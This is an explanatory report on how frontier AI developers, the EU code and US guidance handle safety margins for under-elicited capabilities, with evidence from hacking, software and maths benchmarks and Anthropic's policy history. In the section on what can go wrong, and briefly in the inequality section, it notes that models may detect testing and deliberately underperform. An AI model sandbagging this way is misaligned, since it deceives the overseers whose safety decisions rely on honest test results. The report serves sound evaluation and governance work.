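# Safety margins for under-elicitation in developer frameworks, the EU Code of Practice and US guidance

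## Why a test can understate what a model can do

In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer of advanced AI models sets out which abilities it would regard as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will add if a model has them. The developer's decisions under the framework depend on test results, which show only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Someone else with better software around the same model, or a few more months to experiment, may get it to do more.

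A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured result and the level it treats as dangerous, so that gains of this kind do not take the model past that level unnoticed. Some documents call it a safety buffer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each handle the problem differently in their frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI providers has rules on it, and US government guidance on testing is also relevant.

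### From a test to a decision

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) describes these thresholds as a proxy for risk. Because it is very hard to measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, the developer picks an ability that would make the catastrophe easier and presumes that a model with that ability poses an unacceptable risk without safeguards.

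The developer then tests its new models, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model stays below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. Otherwise, the developer must add the safeguards the framework requires for that threshold, such as filters, user monitoring, or tighter security around the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If those safeguards fall short, most frameworks require the developer to hold back the release or stop development.

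In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, but only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so at least two set thresholds without stating that intention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks also differ in the buffers they keep between test results and thresholds.

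A model may fail at a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the test was poor. Success shows that the model has the ability, unless it memorised the answer, but developers rely on failure when they release a model without extra safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

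### Elicitation, and how a weak attempt gives a low score

Elicitation is the technical work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test. The simplest method is to change the prompt, for instance by telling the model to break a problem into parts or to reason step by step. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser. They can also build scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. For example, scaffolding can feed the result of each action back to the model and keep notes when a task involves more text than the model can handle at once.

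Testers can also improve a model's performance by increasing test-time compute, the computing power the model uses while answering. They can let it reason for longer, or keep the best of many answers. In one set of experiments, METR (2024) had an agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a small set of examples. Testers use it to sharpen a skill and to remove refusals. A model trained to decline dangerous requests will score zero on a test made of them, whether or not it could have answered. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse.

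When testers neglect these levers, the score drops for reasons that have little to do with the model. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list examples. A scaffolding bug may cut off the end of the task instructions. The model may submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused, or do half the task and suggest that a human finish it. Each of these runs counts as a failure, though a modest amount of work would fix the problem. Scores can also drop when testers have done nothing obviously wrong. In the 2024 experiments, two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple one running the same model.

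Under METR's guidelines, testers can deal with this without trying everything. They work first on practice tasks, then run the real ones and read the transcripts of the failures. If the cause is "spurious" (a bug, a refusal, or a bad habit that light training would cure), they fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical point and there is no obvious fix, they make a good-faith effort on the practice tasks and let any remaining failures in the real test stand. Some failures fall in between because fixing them on one task would hurt performance on others, and testers can choose how to treat these. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this neatly.

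Under-elicitation is testing that shows less ability than the model could be made to display. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability measured in a test and the capability achievable with the same model. The achievable capability depends on who is eliciting it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors vary widely in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of good practice, recommends that testers match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage. The same model can therefore have a small gap for a lone amateur and a large one for a well-funded group, so a stated safety margin is incomplete unless the developer says which adversaries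 it has in mind.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited the capability. Academic papers rarely include this information. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models in the paper's audit, about a fifth disclosed whether the testers had switched reasoning on.

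### What can go wrong, and when

Documents on safety margins often run together several errors that have different remedies.

Of the reasons a test can understate what a model can do, weak effort on the day of the test is the one testers can do most about. Other people already knew the technique, but the testers did not use it or used it badly. More time, more skill and a second reviewer all help. A good check is to ask, as METR (2024) proposed in its example protocol for dangerous-capability tests, whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score.

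Even diligent testers cannot apply techniques that are discovered after the test, so they can only forecast the gains from them. Prompts, tools and scaffolding improve while the model itself stays the same. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, a model may fail a test with the tools available today and pass the same test with tools released later. The improvement may come from the developer before its next round of tests, or from outsiders, and METR singles out the case in which someone has stolen the weights. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same opportunity to improve the model's performance.

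A model may also underperform because it detects that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models are increasingly able to detect this.

Ordinary sampling error is different from all of these. A model that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next, so a score from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 30% to 50%. With 400 attempts and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 35% to 45%. METR's protocol has a rule for developers that want to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer either runs the tests again, with a statistical correction for stopping when the result looks good, or treats the model as above the threshold.

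Repeating a test does not correct under-elicitation. If the scaffolding truncates the instructions on every run, 400 runs give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low. Sampling error, which does shrink with more runs, can raise or lower a score, while under-elicitation only lowers it. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't show how large a developer's elicitation gap is.

### The inequality behind a safety margin

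METR's protocol has the evaluator run the tests, combine the results into a score, adjust that score for further scaling and elicitation, and only then compare it with the threshold. Put as a condition for going ahead without stronger safeguards, this says that measured capability, plus the gain expected later, plus an allowance for uncertainty, must stay below the threshold:

*M* + *G* + *U* < *T*

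Here *M* is the measured capability and *T* is the capability threshold. *G* is the improvement the developer expects other people, or its own staff, to get from the same model over the relevant period. That period can end at the next test if the model stays on the developer's servers, but it has no end if anyone can download the weights. *U* covers uncertainty from sampling error and from the possibility that elicitation was too weak during the test, the model held back, or the forecast of *G* is wrong. The safety margin is *T* − *M*, and the condition holds when the margin is larger than *G* + *U*.

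Suppose a hypothetical test is scored from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 60, and a model scores 40, which is 20 points below the threshold. If the developer expects later techniques to add 12 points and allows another 10 for uncertainty, the total is 62, and the model fails the condition.

The four quantities need a common scale, but developers mostly write their thresholds in words. According to the Frontier Model Forum, turning "meaningful help to a novice" into a test score is among the hardest parts of the work. METR proposed one such scale in 2024, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model goes from succeeding to failing. METR was willing to defend only one very cautious threshold on that scale. It said a score under one hour made it unlikely that the model posed more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, including after a further fourfold scale-up.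 Without such a scale, a developer has to argue the inequality in prose, and a phrase like "well below the threshold" can leave *G* and *U* unstated.

### Three ways to satisfy it

A developer can test more thoroughly. In the invented case, another month of work might raise the measured score from 40 to 46. Because the testers would then have tried much of what outsiders would try, the expected gain might fall to 7 and the allowance to 5. The total would be 58, and the model would pass. If the month had instead raised the score to 55, the developer would have learned that its model was much closer to the threshold than it looked. In both cases the extra testing replaces a guess with a measurement, but it takes staff and time, and the developer still has to guess about techniques that do not exist yet.

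A developer can keep a wider margin. If it sets aside 22 points for later gains and uncertainty, any score of 38 or more triggers a response, and it doesn't need to know the exact size of the gap as long as the gap is smaller than 22 points. The margin is hard to choose, because one narrower than the true gap gives false comfort and a very wide one triggers responses to harmless models. Testing more often helps because it shortens the period over which *G* can grow. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly mentions giving results a limited period of validity, as an alternative or supplement to buffer room.

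Alternatively, the developer can put the safeguards in place as if the model had already crossed the threshold. It then doesn't have to prove that the model is below it. Several developers did this in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, after new models set off early warnings or the companies could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. This approach works only if the safeguards are effective. If the framework has a higher threshold, the same inequality applies there, with a larger *T* and the same doubts about *G* and *U*.

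### What each kind of mistake costs

If a developer underestimates what a model can do, it releases a dangerous model with ordinary protections, and much of the harm may fall on people who never dealt with the company. The release can't be reversed if the weights are published. A developer that overestimates the model spends money on unnecessary security and filters, and releases it later.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may err on the side of examining too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. This is hard to dispute when only testing is at stake, since METR designed its protocol to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars. But it isn't enough to decide how wide a margin should be, because crossing into the margin may lead to safeguards and delay as well as more tests.

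METR proposed setting the early thresholds very conservatively, so that crossing one would in many cases lead to a pause and better tests before any expensive safeguards. It acknowledged that the developer would then be designing the new tests under intense pressure, with ample opportunity to build ones that give the result it wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the source of this pressure. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, while third parties bear some of the harm from releasing too early. A developer that estimates its own *G* and *U* therefore has reason to find them small.

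## How large the gap has proved to be

Since 2023 researchers have measured how far a finished model's performance can rise, mostly on tests of hacking, software engineering and mathematics. Developers can use these measurements to estimate the later gain *G*. The gains range from almost nothing to 95 percentage points, depending on the task and on how much the original testers had left untried.

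### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch. It covers tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data.

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a knowledge quiz may be very different improvements, so the survey converts both into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a score *p*, and an enhancement raises the score to *p\**. Let *C′* be the compute needed to train a model that reaches *p\** without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would.

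In one example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 answers to each of a set of mathematical word problems, and a second model, fine-tuned to judge answers, picked one. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had no judge and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Fine-tuning the judge used about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each final answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

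Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the cost of the original training, and about 10% in the most expensive case. Many people can therefore afford to improve a frontier model even though they could never afford to train one. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, which Anthropic had already included in its 2023 policy.

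The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often had only two or three published data points. People who publish a technique tend to report results on tests where it does well. Some of the larger models used for comparison were also trained inefficiently, which makes the techniques look more effective than they were. Several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and training to follow instructions, are now built into commercial models. The survey is therefore better evidence of how much a raw model improves when it is made into a good product than of how much that product can still be improved.

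In March 2024, METR measured the gains from post-training and from better scaffolding separately. It gave agents 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering hard science questions with a web browser. With the simplest scaffolding, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of them (plus or minus 2 points), and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (plus or minus 6). OpenAI's post-training had added about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then kept the June version and improved the prompts, the tools and the way the agent chose its actions. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

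The measured capability *M* already includes the first 25 points if a developer tests the finished model, but a developer that tests a version from partway through training has to add them to *G*. METR's 8 points are closer to what a margin has to cover after release, but METR gave reasons they might be too low. Few of the tasks involved dangerous skills, which OpenAI would have had less reason to train for, and METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

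### What a larger budget adds

Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and testers usually cap the number a model may use on a task. METR's agents in 2024 had 500,000 tokens per task and stopped improving before they used them all. Recent models keep improving over many more tokens, at least at hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran private hacking tests with unusually large token budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI said it had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate exact success rates.

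A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as a time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, here at an 80% success rate. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours.

AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a person a minute and millions on tasks that would take an hour. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and capability thresholds often concern those tasks. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also points to MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch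 AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models could not.

The token budget affects forecasts too. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that extrapolates from tests with small token budgets will underestimate both the current level of ability and how fast it is rising.

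### Scores that outsiders raised

In the budget studies, the testers improved on their own results. In other cases, someone else beat a published score, sometimes by a very large amount.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, collected two examples from hacking. Success rates on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests, from 2024, were originally 5% on one class of memory error and 24% on a harder class. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% the same year with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at about high-school level, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) raised the reported score from 40% to 92% in five weeks by using different prompts, more tools and repeated attempts, as described in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

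A newer model may explain some of the rise in the InterCode comparison. Petrov and Volkov attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but the benchmark paper they cite for the 40% score dates from 2023, before GPT-4o came out.

Petrov and Volkov also held an open contest in March 2025. They chose 20 challenges and expected AI to solve about half, based on their own agent's results on similar ones. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, while their own agent solved 14. One of those four entrants had spent 17 hours designing the entry, and another had spent about 500. The prize pool was $7,500, so it can be cheap to find out how much an in-house team has missed.

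GPT-5 is the case closest to an actual release decision. OpenAI presented GPT-5's reasoning version as the successor to o3, and in OpenAI's pre-release tests the two were about equally good at hacking. GPT-5 could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. About a week after the release, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that their company's automated hacking system passed 79% of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, against 55% with its previous combination of Anthropic and Google models. With GPT-5, the system also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

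XBOW sells this system, and its figures compare different models within it, so they don't show how much the system improved GPT-5's performance. They still cast some doubt on OpenAI's comparison, because GPT-5 and o3 looked equal in OpenAI's tests but performed very differently in XBOW's better system, which had got little out of o3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes other reports of third parties using scaffolding to reveal more hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured.

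ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, provides a cleaner example in a harmless field. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), the small company Poetiq announced its result on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 54% for Poetiq's system built on that model, at about $30 a task. The best commercial model on ARC Prize's list, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, so Poetiq's system must have added at least 16 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score. It also beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more expensive version, which scored 45% at $77 a task.

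Poetiq did this with a refinement loop, software that has the model repeatedly improve its candidate answer. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the emergence of such loops the year's defining theme. According to The Decoder, the company later reported 75% with GPT-5.2 and no special training. One observer objected that the method was specific to these puzzles and might not carry over to other work.

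### Do the gains vary too much for one margin?

A single margin looks unworkable if the gap is 95 points on one test and zero on another. The best evidence for this objection comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), because it used the same scaffolding and methods throughout. The study ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks that don't test hacking. The table gives the average gain in percentage points from three changes.

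| Benchmark | More tokens than usual | Repeated submissions | Ten short attempts in place of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

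The first column covers the range from the top of the usual published budget to the study's own cap. In the last column, the total number of tokens stays the same. The gains overlap, so they can't be added up. Results vary widely around the averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems.

Even so, the gains differ by task. Davidson and colleagues had found this with a single technique, fine-tuning a model on cleaned-up scientific papers. They estimated that it improved performance on a hard mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute about 1,700 times, compared with about 5 times on an easier one. They regarded some of their largest estimates as implausible, but even a much smaller difference between the two benchmarks would show that the gains depend on the task.

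A good part of the difference between tasks comes from how large a budget testers usually allow. The software benchmarks seem to have almost no headroom in the first column because testers already use large budgets for them, up to about 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million, performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25%. A developer can remove this part of the difference by testing every domain until the score stops rising.

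HealthBench shows the limit of that remedy. Scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but letting the models submit again or start over several times still raised the success rate considerably. A tester who looked only at the token curve would have missed these gains, because a flat curve rules out gains only from the thing the tester varied.

The extra attempts matter more when the user can recognise a good answer. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right. This scoring suits hacking, where an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works. Someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks and expensive materials to find out that an answer is wrong, so they gain less from having ten answers.

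Some gains are also weak evidence of danger because they come from fitting the method to the test. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that elicitation can overestimate or underestimate ability, and lists overfitting as one cause. The doubts about Poetiq's method concern overfitting.

The objection holds against using the same fixed margin, in points, for every test, but not against a common rule for finding each margin, such as measuring the curve in each domain and keeping a wider margin where the curve is still rising.

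### Have developers already closed the gap?

METR's small gain from elicitation in 2024 suggested that outsiders could add little once a developer had trained a model well for agent work. Developers now put far more effort into that training, so outsiders might have even less to add.

The strongest support comes from METR (2026), which in February compared its own plain scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. If careful engineering around the model still improved performance, these products should have done better than METR's scaffolds. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamplings. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code fourfold, to 32 million, barely changed its time horizon.

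AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, shows a similar narrowing on SWE-bench, a software engineering test. In late 2024 the best external scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. AISI could not tell whether the difference has since shrunk because scaffolding had stopped mattering, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the newest models. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models gain less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

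METR's comparison has limits that matter for safety margins. Claude Code and Codex are designed for users who check in as the work proceeds, but METR ran them without a user, and GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help instead of continuing. Neither product was built to get the most out of a model on one dangerous task, which is what a determined attacker would try to do. The measurements are also noisy enough that a moderate advantage for one scaffold could easily go unnoticed. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5, at a 50% success rate, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

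The best evidence on the other side comes from hacking. All ten models that AISI ran on its set of hacking puzzles were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, and newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. If this continues, a test with a fixed budget will miss more of what models can do with each generation, even as clever scaffolding adds less.

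Past progress also gives reason to doubt that the techniques have run out. METR ran its 2024 experiments before developers began training models to reason at length, a post-training technique that turned out to improve performance a great deal. Anyone who took METR's 8 points as the upper limit in March 2024 would have been wrong by the end of that year.

The argument applies only to developers who do elicitation work. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed what eight developers had disclosed about their tests. It listed elicitation methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

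The objection holds for general-purpose scaffolding on ordinary software tasks, where the remaining gap now looks small, but not for hacking with a large budget. These studies largely do not test fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its own open-weight model is more relevant to that case.

### How wide a margin would have to be

No sensible margin would have been enough for a hacking test run with a small budget or a poor scaffold. When a score goes from 5% to 100%, the margin would have to cover almost the whole scale. The developer has to repeat the test properly, which is affordable. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost roughly $10,000, at AISI's average of about $10 per attempt with 50 million tokens.

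With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models scored about 2 hours on AISI's time-horizon scale. With 50 million, they scored about 14 hours. If a hypothetical safety threshold were set at 16 hours, the models would look safe by a factor of eight in the first test but would nearly reach the threshold in the second. A developer that tests with only 2.5 million tokens therefore needs a sevenfold margin to make up for the smaller token budget, and a further margin for anything outsiders might invent.

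On this kind of scale gains multiply, so the inequality from the previous section becomes *M* × *G* × *U* < *T*. METR's measurement of Opus 4.5 suggests a value of about four for *U*, because the top of the confidence interval is about four times the central estimate. For *G* there is only informed opinion. METR's researcher doubted that replacing GPT-5 with the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex would more than double the time horizon. With a factor of two for later gains and four for uncertainty, the threshold would have to be eight times the measured horizon. This margin is cautious because it assumes that both errors are large at once, but it applies to a model that testers have already tried with a generous budget and more than one scaffold. Most of the margin comes from measurement noise, which more and longer test tasks would reduce.

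On tests scored in percentage points, a margin of 10 points would have covered METR's 2024 scaffolding gain and the gains from extra tokens on software and medical tests. It would have fallen just short of the average gain from extra tokens on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and well short of Poetiq's gain on ARC-AGI-2. A margin of about 20 points is easier to defend for a well-run test whose scores have levelled off as the budget grows. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the developer can extrapolate to a larger one. For example, at 3 points per doubling, a budget ten times larger would add another 10 points.

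A compute buffer of less than five times would have been too small to cover most of the individual techniques in the 2023 survey. Testers who already use those techniques can justify a smaller buffer, but it is unclear how much smaller. Two researchers, Eli and Joel, tried to forecast future compute-equivalent gains and warned that their work involved a lot of guesswork.

The margin also has to be in place at release. Poetiq needed two days to get stronger results, XBOW about a week, and the InterCode-CTF team five weeks. A developer that retests every few months would have learned of all three results only after they had been achieved.

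None of these studies measured how much later techniques increase the help a model gives a novice with biological weapons. It would be a mistake to use a figure from software, where the gap looks small, or from hacking, where an attacker can check each attempt immediately. A developer that has not measured the gap in biology has little basis for a narrow margin there, and can more easily justify applying the stronger safeguards early.

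## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a numerical buffer to risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has redesigned it twice. The first design had a numerical safety margin. In October 2024 the company replaced the number with a requirement to show that each model was well below the thresholds, and in February 2026 it replaced that requirement with regular reports on the risk from all its models. The table compares one version of each design.

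| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below a threshold | Sixfold in effective compute | "Sufficiently" far below, with headroom of no stated size | None stated |
| What prompts a new assessment | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | A report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |
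| Elicitation effort | Best known techniques, up to 1% of training cost | What a realistic attacker could manage | No standard stated |
| Forecasts | Internal, before each training run | Informal, up to the next round of tests | Part of one threshold, for AI research |
| When in doubt | Pause training and investigate if a test gives warning and safeguards are not ready | Act as though the model has crossed | Discuss it in the report |

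### A factor of six

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, for example with biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model needed stronger security measures than those in place.

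The definition of ASL-3 made some allowance for under-elicitation. A model qualified if it had the ability straight away, or if post-training work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring it out. That work could use the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, but the definition did not cover techniques yet to be invented. By the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, most but not all fine-tuning would fit within the 1% limit.

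The buffer dealt mainly with a different problem. Thorough tests take time and a model keeps improving during training, so it can pass a threshold between one round of tests and the next. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give warning when a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure expresses better performance as the equivalent increase in training compute, so it counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

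Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the tests give warning at 100. At 99 units the tests find nothing, and Anthropic can train the model to 396 units, a fourfold increase, before testing again. The model is then below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5, which is the sixfold buffer divided by the fourfold testing interval. If someone now finds an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, the model performs like one trained with 1,980 units, more than three times the dangerous level. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase.

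A model that Anthropic stops training at 99 units and then releases has more protection, because the same enhancement takes it to 495, which is still under 600. But some techniques in the survey were worth a factor of more than 20, which is over three times the whole buffer. In the inequality *M* × *G* × *U* < *T*, the buffer leaves, just after a test, a factor of six for later gains and uncertainty, but this falls to 1.5 just before the next test.

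In addition to the buffer, Anthropic planned to test every three months to pick up improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Without this rule it could have missed many of them, because it proposed to track effective compute with measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text, which better scaffolding does not affect. It also noted that higher safety levels might need a wider buffer because elicitation was advancing.

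Anthropic also relied partly on the buffer to account for incomplete fine-tuning, because it planned to test some models partway through training. METR found a large gain from GPT-4's post-training, which suggests that this correction could be large.

### Turning the factor into a test

To use the buffer, Anthropic had to convert a factor of six into a test score. For the ability to survive without human help, it listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One required the model to write a program that spreads itself to poorly protected computers. A task counted as passed if the model completed it once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily improve. A model reached the warning level if it passed half the tasks.

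This scoring was more cautious than it sounds. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of passing any one task and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five. A raw success rate of 10% would therefore usually have triggered the warning.

Under the elicitation instructions, Anthropic would train the test model to use a computer and not to refuse, and would allow it up to about $1,000 per attempt. Anthropic had to raise this budget to account for any known optimisation it had not yet built in. Someone would also read the transcripts to check whether the model had failed for a reason the testers could fix, such as giving up early.

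Anthropic wrote that it chose the 50% level to implement the buffer but gave no calculation linking half the tasks to a factor of six. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had used observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it had started tracking such gaps.

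If a released model turned out to be able to pass the warning tests, version 1.0 required Anthropic to stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model. That expectation depended on a link between the buffer and the tests, but in one domain Anthropic had not made that link.

The number could also be a reason for less caution. If a test triggered a warning more than a factor of six too early, and Anthropic confirmed that the model was not close to ASL-3, the company could write new tests and resume training.

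### An argument in place of a number

Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure in version 2.0, in October 2024. According to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because specific methods can go out of date as research moves on, and because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how wide a buffer should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the new design. Anthropic would first quickly check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. It would do a full assessment if the model had four times the effective compute of that earlier model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used elapsed time as the threshold for these improvements because it had no way to measure them.

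According to Anthropic, the earlier three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. A longer interval gives outsiders more time to improve a model before the developer tests it again. It can still be worthwhile if staff use the extra time for better elicitation, because the measured score then starts closer to the model's real ability.

In a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The margin therefore had to cover only the gains that Anthropic expected.

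A developer that based its expectations on the small gain METR found from scaffolding in March 2024 could have met Anthropic's standard and still kept too narrow a margin, because it would not have anticipated the reasoning training that arrived later that year.

To meet the elicitation standard, researchers now had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers. Because an attacker might steal the weights or bypass the safety training, they had to test versions of the model without that training. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

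The new standard makes more sense than a fixed share of training cost, which has little to do with what an attacker can afford. For a training run costing $100 million, 1% is $1 million, far more than most lone amateurs could spend but within reach of a criminal group that has stolen the weights. However, outsiders can't check the new standard as easily as a budget, because Anthropic had to decide for itself what a realistic attacker could do.

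Anthropic also had to forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve, and how the model would score on the same tasks in the next round of tests. These forecasts were informal, and Anthropic wrote that it hoped to improve them until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

A footnote on headroom is the closest version 2.2 comes to a safety margin. Anthropic included headroom in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing, and produced a model that crossed a threshold. It didn't say how much headroom it included, and acknowledged that such future effects are very difficult to estimate. The footnote doesn't mention customers who build better scaffolding around the model, and although the main standard covered them, it didn't give a number for the margin either.

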